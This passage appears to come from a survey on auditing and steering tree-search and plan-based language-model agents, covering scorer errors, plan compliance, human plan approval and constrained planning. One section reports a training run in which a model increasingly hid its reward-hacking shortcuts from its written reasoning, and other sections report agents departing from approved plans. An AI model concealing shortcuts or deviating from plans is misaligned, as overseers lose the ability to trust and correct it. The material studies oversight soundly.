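where V is the branch's value, N the visits to its parent, n its own visits and w a constant that sets the amount of exploration. Unlike AlphaGo's formula, this one contains no prior, so it doesn't hold back a branch that the model considers unlikely. Suppose w is 1 and a good branch gets a value of only 0.2 on its first visit, while its one rival is worth 0.6. The search returns to the good branch after three visits to the rival.

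The model's output probabilities still limit the tree at the expansion step, because an action enters the tree only if the model writes it. If each sample has a 5% chance of containing a particular action, there is only a 23% chance that the action appears in any of five independent samples.

The evaluation in step 3 combines two numbers:

V = λ · (the model's score) + (1 − λ) · (self-consistency)

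Self-consistency is higher for actions that the model proposes repeatedly, and λ sets its relative weight. Zhou and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time and tested each version on 100 questions from HotPotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from at least two Wikipedia passages.

| Version | Share of questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.63 |
| Without written reflections | 0.58 |
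| With a depth-first search that prunes low scores | 0.42 |
| Without the model's score | 0.37 |

The language model's scores therefore contributed more than any other part tested, and the ability to return to a branch also mattered. However, the agent received feedback from the environment on whether each answer was correct, and it could make up to 50 attempts. Without that feedback, an agent would have to decide for itself when to stop.

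Because the environment supplies the result of every action, the tree contains no mispredicted situations like those in the Tug of War trees. However, the agent has to be able to undo its actions, which Zhou and colleagues acknowledge isn't possible in every environment. For example, an agent can't explore the branch "send the email" without actually sending it.

### The case for trees in plain language

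Yao and colleagues argue that their method makes a model's decisions easier to interpret because the record consists of readable reasoning. In *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, a survey of agent designs, Nowaczyk (2025) argues that search also gives operators control, because the number of branches per step, the depth of the tree and the scoring rule are explicit settings that they can limit and log. Nowaczyk also advises developers to store every node, score and controller decision, together with the model version and the reason the search stopped, so that they can replay the search.

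The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini argue in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023) that agents built around a language model are safer than agents that acquire their goals through training and keep them in unreadable weights. An agent built around a language model can store its goals, beliefs and plans as sentences, so people can set a goal by writing it down and read a plan before the agent acts on it.

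The design of *Tree of Thoughts* partly supports this argument. At each step of the Game of 24, the model receives the remaining numbers as text, so a reader can see what one step passes on to the next. As with the game programs, however, a reader can use the log to recompute the controller's choices but not to explain the model's proposals and scores. The settings that Nowaczyk lists also don't make the scores more accurate. For example, doubling the number of branches won't stop a scorer from rejecting "agend".

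### How good the scorer has to be

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, measured how much agents' performance depends on the scorer. Their agents wrote database queries for two benchmarks, Spider and Bird, and short Python programs for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers compared tree search with re-ranking, in which the agent writes several complete programs and submits the one that scores highest.

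One study simulated scorers of different quality by taking correct scores and reversing a fixed share of them. When the scorer's accuracy was 80% or less, tree search did worse than simpler methods. It began to beat them only at about 90% accuracy, and it took at least 10 to 20 times as long.

The researchers then tested language models as scorers by showing each model pairs of programs, one correct and one incorrect, and counting how often it preferred the correct one. GPT-4 Turbo did so 76% of the time on both database benchmarks and 94% of the time on GSM8K, but it was too expensive for the full experiments. The cheaper models were less accurate. The researchers examined 50 pairs that one of them, CodeLlama-13B, had misjudged, and found that in half of these it preferred a query that would not run.

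Scorers were much more accurate when given the results of running the programs. CodeLlama's accuracy rose from 58% to 84% on Spider and from 49% to 80% on Bird. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved with the strongest scorers in the full experiments, which were given these results, and with a perfect scorer.

| Benchmark | Re-ranking, real scorer | Tree search, real scorer | Re-ranking, perfect scorer | Tree search, perfect scorer |
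|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 70.3 | 67.5 | 71.0 | 76.2 |
| Bird | 23.7 | 21.7 | 27.0 | 29.3 |
| GSM8K | 47.6 | 51.0 | 64.1 | 73.0 |

With a perfect scorer, tree search scored higher in every comparison, though only its gain on Spider was statistically significant. With real scorers, it took longer without reliably improving results. Chen and colleagues also examined 61 tasks that re-ranking solved and tree search did not. In 35 of them, the scorer had ranked a wrong program above a correct one. Once a wrong partial program had a high score, the search explored little else.

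These models are now old, and current ones are probably better judges. But they also propose better steps, which are harder for the scorer to tell apart. *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* (2024) attributes the advantage of larger models in such searches to the steps they generate, not to how well they judge them.

### More branches, worse results

In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) tested whether a larger search makes up for an imperfect scorer. Their search wrote eight continuations for every partial solution it had kept, scored them all with a trained network and kept the best. They compared this with writing the same number of complete solutions independently, without scoring any steps. A method succeeded on a problem if at least one of its final solutions was correct.

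The table shows the search's advantage in percentage points for DeepSeekMath, a model with seven billion weights, on MATH. MATH is a set of competition problems with five levels of difficulty.

| Problems | 1 final solution | 32 final solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 |
| Level 5, with none in training | +1.2 | −32.8 |

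Search did better than generating solutions independently when each method could produce only one solution, but clearly worse when each could produce 32. Its disadvantage was largest on hard and unfamiliar problems, where people would most want its help. The measure somewhat favours independent solutions, because someone who needs a single answer still has to pick it out of the 32.

To find the cause, Yu and colleagues went back to the dropped branches and had the model continue each partial solution 4 or 16 times. They counted a partial solution as good if any continuation reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches, the model had written a good partial solution at some step and the scorer had dropped every good one. Repeated selection makes this likely even with a decent scorer. If each round has a 90% chance of keeping at least one good branch, independently of the other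 rounds, the chance that a good branch survives eight rounds is only 43%.

An auditor who can recognize a correct answer can use the same test on any search whose steps are text, because the model can resume a dropped branch when the auditor pastes it back in. Unlike the rule checks on the Tug of War agent's trees, this test covers discarded options.

### Why search selects for scoring errors

A search that picks the branch with the highest score tends to pick an overrated one, just as the latent-state planners chose mispredicted plans. Suppose ten branches are equally good, and each score is the true value plus an independent, normally distributed error. The branch with the highest score is the one with the largest error, and on average it is overrated by about 1.5 standard deviations. With 100 branches, it is overrated by about 2.5. If every branch has a 50% chance of success and the errors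 have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the winner's logged score will average about 65% with ten branches and 75% with 100.

Usually some branches really are better than others. If the true values are also normally distributed, then on average

share of the winner's lead that is error = σ² / (σ² + τ²)

where the lead is the winner's score minus the average score, σ is the standard deviation of the errors and τ is that of the true values. When the two are equal, half of the lead is error. The other half is real, so under these assumptions a larger search still finds better branches, although it overrates them more.

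A larger search can select a worse branch if the scorer gives a few bad branches very high scores. If one branch in 100 is wrong but receives the top score, a search over 10 branches has about a 10% chance of including such a branch, and a search over 100 has about a 63% chance.

Chen and colleagues found an error of this sort in a related method, in which a model repeatedly revises a program and keeps the version with the highest score. CodeLlama ignored the instruction to write a corrected program and added explanations in English. The explanations shared words with the question, which raised the score, but the program no longer ran. Accuracy on GSM8K fell to 10%, compared with 39% for a single attempt without planning. Adding a check that the program runs raised accuracy to 42%.

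The winner's recorded score is therefore a poor estimate of its quality. Scoring the winner again gives a fairer estimate, because the new random error didn't affect which candidate won. Rescoring doesn't correct consistent errors, such as KataGo's misjudgment of rings of stones, so running the program or checking the sum is safer where possible.

### A readable step may omit its reason

Even with perfect scores, an auditor would need to know whether the written steps reflect what drove the model. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) calls written reasoning a boon for safety researchers because they can check it, but warns that models don't always write down their actual reasoning.

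Google has since published evidence that training can widen the gap. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways to get a high score without doing the task properly) accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the passage that gives the details, from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

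The model failed to mention 11.2% of its shortcuts at the start of the run and 36.4% by the end. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in its reasoning, while features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions. In a comparable run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty is the likely cause of the decline in mentions.

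Suppose the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, from 100 to 126. Shortcuts not mentioned in the text would have risen from 11 to 46, and mentioned ones would have fallen from 89 to 80. An auditor who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would have reported an improvement even though the behaviour had got worse.

The model in this run wrote ordinary reasoning rather than a search tree, but a tree could have the same problem. If a scorer marks down any step that openly proposes a shortcut, the search drops a branch described as "return the expected output without computing it", but may keep one that does the same thing and is described as "simplify the function". If developers then train the model on the winning branches, it may learn to prefer the second wording. Dragan and Popa give the accident as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning. A search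 that scores written steps can't fully follow that rule, because it chooses branches by judging their text.

The finding weakens Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument without refuting it. At the end of the run, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts, so a reader could have caught those. Whether an agent carries out the plan it has written is a separate question.

### Where external search survives

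DeepSeek reported in 2025 that Monte Carlo tree search had not worked well for training its reasoning model R1. Text offers far more possible continuations than a chess position, and DeepSeek found it hard to train a value model that could judge partial answers reliably. It instead trained R1 by reinforcement learning on complete answers. A model trained this way can try an approach, find a problem and start again within a single stretch of reasoning. The reasoning text may describe several alternatives, but no controller records a separate score for each or the reason for abandoning it.

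Search also shapes models through their training data. *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, an August 2026 survey by Wei, Zhang and colleagues, describes systems that use MCTS to find good solutions and then train a language model on them. The trained model can produce similar reasoning without a tree, much as MuZero's policy network learns to imitate its search. An auditor of the trained model therefore has no search tree to inspect for a given decision.

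According to the survey, external search works best where a program can check the final answer, as in mathematics and coding. In those fields, researchers routinely report gains of 10% to 40% from MCTS methods over a model that writes one answer directly. For open-ended writing, the gains are usually marginal. Where the scores are only weakly related to correctness, more search can lower accuracy, so the problem Yu and colleagues measured in small models remains a concern.

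Some systems in the survey still build explicit trees. SWE-Search, for example, applies MCTS to software engineering, and SELA uses tree search to automate machine learning experiments. A branch in such a system can be a version of a program or an experiment, and its score can come from a test or a measured result. These trees are easier to audit than the Game of 24 tree because a person can rerun the program and compare the outcome with the log.

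A search that relies on tests can also choose a faulty program. When LATS writes programs, the language model also writes four tests per task, and the search submits the program that passes the most. With GPT-4, LATS solved 92.7% of the tasks in the HumanEval benchmark, compared with 80.1% for GPT-4 alone. But a faulty program can pass all four tests if they don't cover the case where it fails, and a search that tries more programs has more chances to find one like this. An auditor therefore needs to run the chosen program on tests that the search never used.

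## Do language model agents carry out the plans they declare?

Many language model agents write a single plan before acting, rather than building a search tree. An overseer can read the plan and object before the agent acts, but this helps only if the agent follows the plan. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents follow their plans, and whether software that forces them to do so makes them more successful.

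### One agent under three conditions

The researchers tested three language models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, on four benchmarks. ALFWorld has 134 household tasks in a simulated home that the agent controls through text. Mind2Web and WebArena have 1,341 and 204 tasks on websites, and SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software problems to fix. Each model worked under three conditions:

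1. *No plan.* The model chooses an action, reads the result and chooses the next action.
2. *Plan as text.* The model first writes a plan, which the software adds to the prompt of the same loop. Nothing makes the model follow it.
3. *Enforced plan.* The model chooses one of four kinds of plan, and ordinary code passes the task to a program built to execute that kind.

A *predefined* plan is a fixed list of steps. With a *sequential* plan, the agent carries out one step at a time and may revise the remaining steps after seeing the result. A *hierarchical* plan splits the task into subgoals and smaller tasks, which a coordinator assigns to workers. In *search*, the model writes several competing plans, the agent executes each one, and a language model judge picks the best result.

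### How the verifier decides that an agent kept its plan

A rule-based program, the verifier, checked the runs in which the plan was only text. It discarded any text in the plan that didn't call for an action, then tried to match each remaining step to something the agent did. The agent counted as following its plan only if every step had a match and the matches came in the declared order. Extra actions in between were allowed.

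For example, one agent planned to take a mug from the countertop, clean it in the sink and put it in the coffee machine. It went to the wrong countertop first, but then did everything in order, so it kept its plan. Another planned to heat a tomato and throw it in the garbage can. It kept opening, closing and examining the microwave and never reached the garbage can, so the last steps of its plan had no matching actions.

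The verifier doesn't check whether an action worked. Its verdicts are also rough, because people disagree about what counts as keeping to a plan. Two people who judged the same 100 ALFWorld runs agreed on 71% of them, compared with about 55% expected by chance. Their Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.35. The verifier's kappa was 0.31 with one of them and 0.34 with the other.

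### How often the agents kept their plans

The table shows the share of runs in which the agent kept a plan that it had only as text.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Mind2Web | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| WebArena | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

The full range is 12% to 68%, but the paper's abstract gives 22% to 45% "across three benchmarks". The abstract's range leaves out WebArena, where the rates were mostly higher, and Gemma's 12.1% on SWE-bench. Several of the paper's other SWE-bench tables have no Gemma results, so the researchers may have written the abstract's range before they added that figure.

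Oota and colleagues attribute the higher rates on WebArena to short plans, averaging 3.3 to 3.8 steps. But their table shows that the plans average 5.1 to 6.7 steps, about as long as those on the other benchmarks, so the difference needs another explanation.

Within each benchmark, agents kept long plans much less often than short ones. On ALFWorld, Gemma kept 91.7% of its shortest plans (up to three steps), 49.6% of plans with four or five steps, 4.8% of those with six or seven, and none with eight or more. Longer plans have more steps to miss, but that alone would cause a much smaller decline. If Gemma had kept every step with the same probability, a rate of 91.7% for three-step plans would imply about 97% per step and about 79% for eight-step plans.

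The type of plan may explain part of the decline. On ALFWorld, Gemma kept to 49.4% of its sequential plans, which averaged 4.3 steps, but only 0.8% of its hierarchical plans, which averaged ten. The agents could also take only 24 actions per task, which left less room for detours in a long plan.

### What enforcement added

According to the abstract, enforcement nearly doubled the success rate on ALFWorld, from 48% to 92%, and lifted it on SWE-bench Verified from 36% to 44%. Both results are for DeepSeek-V4, using whichever kind of plan worked best on that benchmark for every task. The gains were smaller when the model chose the kind of plan itself.

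| Benchmark | No plan | Plan as text | Enforced, model's choice | Enforced, best single kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 44.0% | 48.0% | 72.1% | 91.8% (search) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 38.4% | 36.0% | 41.5% | 44.2% (hierarchical) |
| WebArena | 45.5% | 47.2% | 46.0% | 58.0% (search) |
| Mind2Web | 5.8% | 3.8% | 5.1% | 5.7% (search) |

The models were poor at matching the kind of plan to the task. When the researchers randomly reassigned each model's choices among the tasks, the expected success rate stayed about the same. An overseer therefore learns little about a task from the kind of plan the model picks for it.

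Search also benefits from several attempts at each task. To measure this, the researchers ran the agent without a plan three times and let the same judge choose among the results. DeepSeek-V4 then solved 52.6% of the ALFWorld tasks, compared with 91.8% for search. But on SWE-bench, three attempts without a plan did slightly better than search.

The programs for hierarchical plans and search also call the language model more often than the simple loop does, so keeping the plan may not explain all of the gains. However, Oota and colleagues found that more computation did not consistently lead to more success.

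### Enforcement fixes the order, not the content

An enforced plan guarantees an overseer only that the code hands out the steps in the prescribed order. The model still decides how to carry out each step, and it may do so badly or run out of actions before finishing. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek-V4's hierarchical plans averaged 13.7 steps, of which the agent completed two. It finished the whole plan in 0.5% of tasks.

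Sequential plans score much better, with every step completed on ALFWorld. But the agent may rewrite the remaining steps as it goes, and the scoring instructions apply to the revised plan. An agent could therefore get a perfect score after dropping most of the plan an overseer had approved.

Search raises a more serious problem because the agent must act on an option to explore it, as in Language Agent Tree Search. It carries out every candidate plan, an average of 3.35 per task, and the judge can assess each plan only after it has been carried out. The researchers reset the environment before each attempt, which is easy in a simulated home. An agent that booked flights this way could buy three tickets before the judge chose one. Where actions can't be undone, the overseer would have to approve every candidate plan in advance.

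### When leaving the plan helps

Following a plan helps only if the plan is good. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, studied this in 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model repair software. Its standard plan has four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the code and check the fix. The researchers gave four models this plan, no plan, or one of six variations of it.

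Their compliance score is more forgiving than the all-or-nothing verifier. It combines three numbers between 0 and 1:

compliance = (share of planned phases carried out × share in the right order × penalty for phases outside the plan)^(1/3)

If an agent writes its test before looking at the code but otherwise follows the plan, three of its four phases are in order and it scores 0.75^(1/3), or about 0.91. The verifier in the other study would count the same run as a failure.

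All four models solved fewer problems without the standard plan. But after allowing for random variation between runs, each also solved some problems only without it, from 4 to 16 of the 497 depending on the model. In the cases the researchers inspected, the plan had led the model to write a faulty test, which it then kept trying to satisfy. Without the plan, it skipped the test and wrote a correct fix. The researchers caution that the models may have seen some of these solutions in training.

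Agents did worse with an incomplete plan than with no plan. GPT-5 mini, for example, did much worse when the plan left out the final check. The results for DeepSeek-R1 are harder to interpret because changing the plan often made the model write commands in a format the software couldn't read.

Some departures from the plan were sensible. When the researchers changed the plan to put the test after the fix, Devstral-small, a coding model, often wrote the test first anyway. GPT-5 mini tended to skip the test on easy problems and follow the plan more closely on hard ones. Other departures looked more like forgetting, since repeating the plan every five steps raised the success rate of all four models.

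An overseer can't judge these departures by the success rate alone. Suppose people approve 100 plans, of which 80 would succeed if followed. If an agent abandons ten of those 80 and fails, and abandons ten of the other 20 and succeeds, its success rate is still 80%. But in 20 cases it has done something nobody approved, and the overseer doesn't know which 20 unless someone checks the actions.

### People trust plausible plans

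Human approval would make strict compliance safer if people reliably rejected bad plans. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people recruited online. Each person did six everyday tasks with an assistant based on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which wrote a plan for each task and then carried it out in a simulation.

The researchers divided the participants into four groups. One group could edit the plans, one could correct the assistant's actions during execution, one could do both and one could do neither. Everyone said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct result. Three of the six initial plans had flaws, and the researchers rated every plan from 1 to 5. They counted trust as justified if a person trusted a plan rated 5 or distrusted one with a lower rating.

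The table gives ranges where the two groups in each condition differed.

| Task | Initial plan rating | Rating after editing | Trust justified, no editing | Trust justified, editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 11–20% | 13–27% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3.0 | 2.9 | 11–21% | 17–20% |
| Book a TV repair | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 3–10% | 7–10% |
| Set an alarm | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 94–97% | 80–90% |
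| Book flights | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 84–87% | 82–90% |
| Plan a trip | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 81% | 75–85% |

Among people who could not edit the plans, 79% to 97% trusted each flawed plan. Trust was justified in about 50% of all cases, the same score a person would get by trusting every plan. He and colleagues suggest that the plans misled people because they were clearly structured and seemed to cover the task.

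The plan for the currency task had a small flaw. It put the user's two transactions in one step, but the assistant could perform only one action per step. Without editing, no participant got a correct result. Editing raised the success rate to only 10–13%, even though the tutorial had explained the one-action rule and participants had a button for splitting a step.

Editing also damaged good plans. In the alarm task, the success rate was 89–95% without editing and 75–82% with it. Across all six tasks, editing slightly lowered the average plan rating and did not significantly change the success rate. People who could edit found the work more demanding and were less confident in the plans, but they were no better at telling good plans from bad.

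Even with a top-rated plan, the assistant failed in 235 of 717 cases. In about half of these failures, it chose the right kind of action but got a detail wrong, such as an amount or a date. In most of the others, it failed to produce a valid action. In the trip task, letting people correct the assistant's actions raised the success rate from 3–6% to 22–23%, because some noticed that it had picked an itinerary that didn't fit the request, a mistake they couldn't have caught by reading the plan.

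GPT-3.5 is an old model, and no participant had real money at stake. Current models write better plans, so flaws should be rarer, but the study gives no reason to think people would notice the remaining ones.

### Planning together with the agent

Users can also approve an agent's plan in conversation with it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that software developers already draft plans with their agents, partly because agents left alone often fill gaps in the instructions incorrectly.

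*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft system whose agent asks about unclear requests and shows its plan as a list of steps before acting. The user can edit the list or ask for changes, and the agent starts only when the user accepts it. Code then tracks the current step, but a language model decides when a step is complete, so the progress bar shows the system's own judgment of its work. If the plan stops working, the agent has to propose a new one and get the user's approval.

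The developers tested the system on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, with a language model playing the user. The agent alone answered 30.3% correctly. This rose to 51.9% when the simulated user had extra information about each task, including a human-written plan, and to 42.6% when the simulated user ran on a stronger model but had no extra information.

These gains don't show how much planning together helped, because the simulated user also helped during the task and supplied the final answer when the agent had none, which happened in 18% of tasks in the version with extra information. A model that has read a correct plan is also a much better reviewer than the people who trusted the flawed currency plan.

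In a study with 12 real users, many edited the plans, usually to add personal preferences. Four said the agent followed the plans faithfully, but three complained it had ignored their changes. One user noticed that the agent was looking up aquarium prices on an unofficial website and decided to trust the result anyway.

Users can change a plan more reliably by hand than by asking a language model to change it. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes AMBIPOM, which draws a plan as a graph of subtasks. If the user adds or deletes a subtask by hand, code makes exactly that change, but if the user asks for a change in words, a language model rewrites the plan and may alter other parts too. To limit this, the user can select a few subtasks and have the model rewrite only those.

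Magentic-UI asks for approval again when its plan changes, so it can abandon a bad plan without acting on one that nobody has seen. These requests take up the user's attention. Three of the 12 users found it excessive to approve a new plan after requesting the change themselves, and several didn't want to be asked before the agent put an item in a shopping cart. But most of those who commented on payments wanted to be asked first. Magentic-UI therefore checks individual actions separately. It always asks before actions its developers marked as irreversible, never asks before harmless ones such as scrolling, and uses a language model to determine whether to ask before the rest.

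*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) proposes fewer interruptions. The agent asks the user about an unclear choice only if the choice affects later work. Before it reports its results, it has to review any significant changes it made to the plan. The overseer learns about those changes from the review only after the agent has acted. Because the agent conducts the review itself, someone still has to compare its account with the record of its actions.

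## Steering a planner by removing unsafe branches

People who reviewed an assistant's plans for everyday tasks trusted most of the flawed ones. Another way to steer a planner is to set a limit in advance and have ordinary code enforce it during the search. If the planner builds a tree, the code can remove every branch it predicts will break the limit, and the policy network and evaluator don't need retraining.

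### Reward under a limit on cost

Such a planner keeps track of two quantities. Reward measures how well the task is going, and cost measures harm or the use of something scarce. The planner has to

maximize expected reward, subject to expected cost ≤ limit

where both expectations are averages over the random results of its actions. Suppose the limit is 1 and the planner has three branches.

| Branch | Expected reward | Expected cost |
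|---|---|---|
| Left | 12 | 1.4 |
| Middle | 10 | 0.8 |
| Right | 9 | 1.3 |

The older method puts a price on cost and searches for the branch with the highest value of

reward − price × cost

After each search cycle, the program raises the penalty weight if the expected cost is above the limit and lowers it if the cost is below. At a weight of 1, Left scores 10.6 and Middle 9.2, so the search still chooses Left. Middle scores highest once the weight passes about 3.3.

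Finding the right penalty for unsafe actions takes many iterations, during which the search also explores unsafe branches. *Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent* (2024) reports that a single penalty for the whole tree can also keep the search from finding the best sequence of actions, and uses a separate penalty at each node instead.

### Cutting branches with a safety critic

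In *C-MCTS*, Parthasarathy, Kontes and colleagues (2023) replaced the penalty weight with a safety critic, a set of neural networks that predict an action's future cost. They trained the critic beforehand in an accurate but slow simulator, where they ran the planner with many different penalty weights to collect examples of both reckless and cautious behaviour.

After training, the planner searches with a faster, cruder simulator and consults the critic whenever it expands the tree. It cuts an action if

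cost so far on the path + γᵗ × predicted future cost > limit

where t is the number of steps from the root and γ is the discount on later costs, 0.95 in the experiments. If the networks in the critic disagree too much, the planner ignores their prediction and keeps the branch.

In the example, all three branches start at the root, so the path cost is still zero. Suppose the disagreement limit is 0.5 and the planner runs 1,000 cycles.

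| Branch | Predicted cost | Disagreement | Decision | Visits | Average reward in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1.4 | 0.1 | cut | 0 | none |
| Middle | 0.8 | 0.1 | keep | 700 | 10 |
| Right | 1.3 | 0.7 | keep | 300 | 9 |

The planner chooses Middle. The log contains no reward for Left because the search never examined it, so an auditor can't tell that the limit reduced the planner's reward by two points. If the program saves only the tree, Left looks like any action that a low prior kept out of the search. The program also has to save the critic's prediction, the disagreement and the limit so that an auditor can recompute the decision to remove Left.

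Right stayed in the tree although its predicted cost was over the limit. Had its reward been 11, the planner would have chosen it.

### A rover and a windy grid

Parthasarathy and colleagues compared their method with CC-MCP, a 2018 planner that adjusts a penalty. In the Rocksample task, a rover crosses a grid, trying to collect good rocks and avoid bad ones. Each use of its sensor counts as 1 toward a discounted total that must not exceed 1. The table shows the average reward.

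| Grid | Rocks | CC-MCP, about a million cycles | C-MCTS, 1,024 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 by 5 | 7 | 13.72 | 13.93 |
| 7 by 7 | 8 | 9.83 | 11.0 |
| 11 by 11 | 11 | 5.26 | 7.14 |

C-MCTS also broke the cost limit in fewer episodes, even though its average cost was closer to the limit. Ordinary MCTS, given the best cost penalty in advance, earned similar rewards but often broke the limit.

The comparison leaves out critic training, and the methods use different amounts of computation per cycle. The constraint in this task is a measurement budget, so the results are better evidence about keeping to a budget than about preventing harm.

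The second task tested what happens when the planner's model is wrong. An agent had to cross an 8-by-8 grid without entering any unsafe square. In eight squares at the top, wind pushed it down one square 30% of the time, but the planner's model left out the wind. CC-MCP used that model to estimate costs, and in some episodes it sent the agent along the windy route and broke the cost limit, even with about a million cycles. The critic in C-MCTS had trained in a simulator where the wind blew 25% of the time. It removed the windy route from the search, and the agent stayed within the limit in all 100 episodes.

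The critic succeeded because its simulator was better than the planner's. In another Rocksample test, the training simulator overstated the accuracy of the rover's sensor, and the rover behaved less safely when this error was larger.

Requiring closer agreement within the critic also made the rover less safe. When Parthasarathy and colleagues lowered the accepted disagreement from 0.5 to 0.1, the planner discarded most of the critic's predictions, kept the corresponding branches and exceeded the cost limit. Cutting every branch with an uncertain prediction instead would be safer but could leave the planner with few options.

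### A limit on the average allows bad runs

In the three-branch example, a planner can solve the stated problem better by mixing branches than by choosing Middle every time. If it picks Left with probability one-third and Middle otherwise, its expected cost is exactly 1 and its expected reward is 10.67. This meets the limit, but whenever the planner picks Left, the expected cost is 1.4.

*Threshold UCT* (Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný and colleagues, 2024) presents a planner that mixes actions this way. Each node stores a curve of the best reward available at each level of cost. In a simulation of Manhattan traffic, the agent earned rewards for reaching maintenance jobs and incurred a cost for arriving late. Its average cost stayed within the limit in 75% of the settings tested and exceeded it only slightly in the rest. The older price method stayed within the limit in 94% of settings, but earned up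 to ten times less because it refused almost every job. A low violation rate can therefore mean that a planner is doing very little.

Neither method limits rare disasters. Suppose an action has a cost of 0 in 95% of runs and 10 in the other 5%. Its average cost is 0.5, so it passes a limit of 1. *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* (Zhang, Ghosh and Lan, 2025) instead limits the average cost of the worst runs. The worst 5% of runs in this example have an average cost of 10, so the action fails the same limit.

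Their guarantee requires a lot of search. For one cost limit, every internal node needs at least

4 · ln(2/δ) / (w² · ε²)

visits, where w is the share of runs that counts as the worst, δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails and ε is the accepted error in the cost. With w and δ at 0.05 and ε at 0.1, this is about 590,000 visits per node. The rover's planner ran 1,024 cycles in total.

### Shields

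A shield blocks actions using a rule derived from a formal model of the environment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes one shield that removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses and another that corrects the agent's choice afterwards. A classical shield allows an action only if the agent can still avoid every bad state from then on, whatever the environment does.

*Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) applies this idea to a tree search for a robot that can't observe its exact situation. Before each search, the program lists a sample of the situations the robot might be in and removes any action from the root that could lead from one of them to a position with no safe way forward. The sample can miss a dangerous situation.

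When some risk is unavoidable, a shield has to allow bad outcomes up to a chosen probability. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, proved that no such shield can both guarantee this limit and leave every safe policy alone. In a version of their example, a coin flip puts the agent in one of two rooms. Each room offers a safe action and one that always ends badly, and the limit on bad endings is 50%. A policy can therefore take the bad action in either room, but not in both. When the agent is in one room, the shield has no information about what it would have done in the other. Allowing the bad action in both rooms would be unsafe, and blocking it in either would interfere with a safe policy.

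A planner with a tree can avoid this problem by deciding in advance what to do in both rooms and dividing the permitted risk between them. It then has to keep to that division, and Kurečka and colleagues show how the older price method can fail to do so. In their example, an action leads with equal probability to a situation with an unavoidable cost of 1 or to one where the agent can avoid all cost. If the limit on expected cost is 0.5, the first situation uses all of it, so the agent must incur no cost in the second. The price method still allows a cost of 0.5 there, which brings the expected cost to 0.75.

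### Safety scores for partial answers

Similar methods can steer a language model while it writes. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) presents InferenceGuard, which generates several continuations of an answer, scores them and extends the best. A small critic uses the model's internal activity to predict whether the finished answer will stay within a safety budget. InferenceGuard heavily penalizes continuations that the critic predicts will exceed the budget.

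InferenceGuard kept 91.04% of answers within the budget with Alpaca-7B, a model without safety training, and 100% with Beaver-7B, which had it. The paper proves that an optimal policy for its version of the problem is safe with probability approaching one, if a safe policy exists. In practice, InferenceGuard tries a limited number of continuations and relies on a learned critic, so about 9% of Alpaca's answers still exceeded the budget. A separate model scored the answers, so "safe" here means that an answer's score was within the budget.

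Filtering can also change answers that were already safe. In *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) filter individual tokens (words or parts of words) by a safety score. A single threshold limits the probability of changing an answer that would have been safe without filtering, and allowing a higher probability increases safety.

A language model that knows the rules may still be a poor critic. According to *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025), models recognized dangerous actions described in general terms more than 98% of the time, but their performance fell by more than 23% when they had to spot the same risks in records of an agent's actions. The paper's remedy is a separate checker that first rewrites the record as a general description.

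### What each lever changes

Cutting branches is one of several ways to steer a planner. The table compares these with the main ways to steer a pure policy.

| Lever | What it changes | What it leaves unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Cut branches | Which futures the planner can choose | The priors, value estimates and transition model |
| Change the reward or the evaluator at the leaves | How the planner ranks futures | The priors, which still favour the old goal |
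| Change the search budget | How many futures the planner compares | The goal and any consistent errors in the networks |
| Block a pure policy's outputs | The next action | The preferences behind later actions |
| Retrain a pure policy | Its preferences in many situations | The lack of a record of rejected options |

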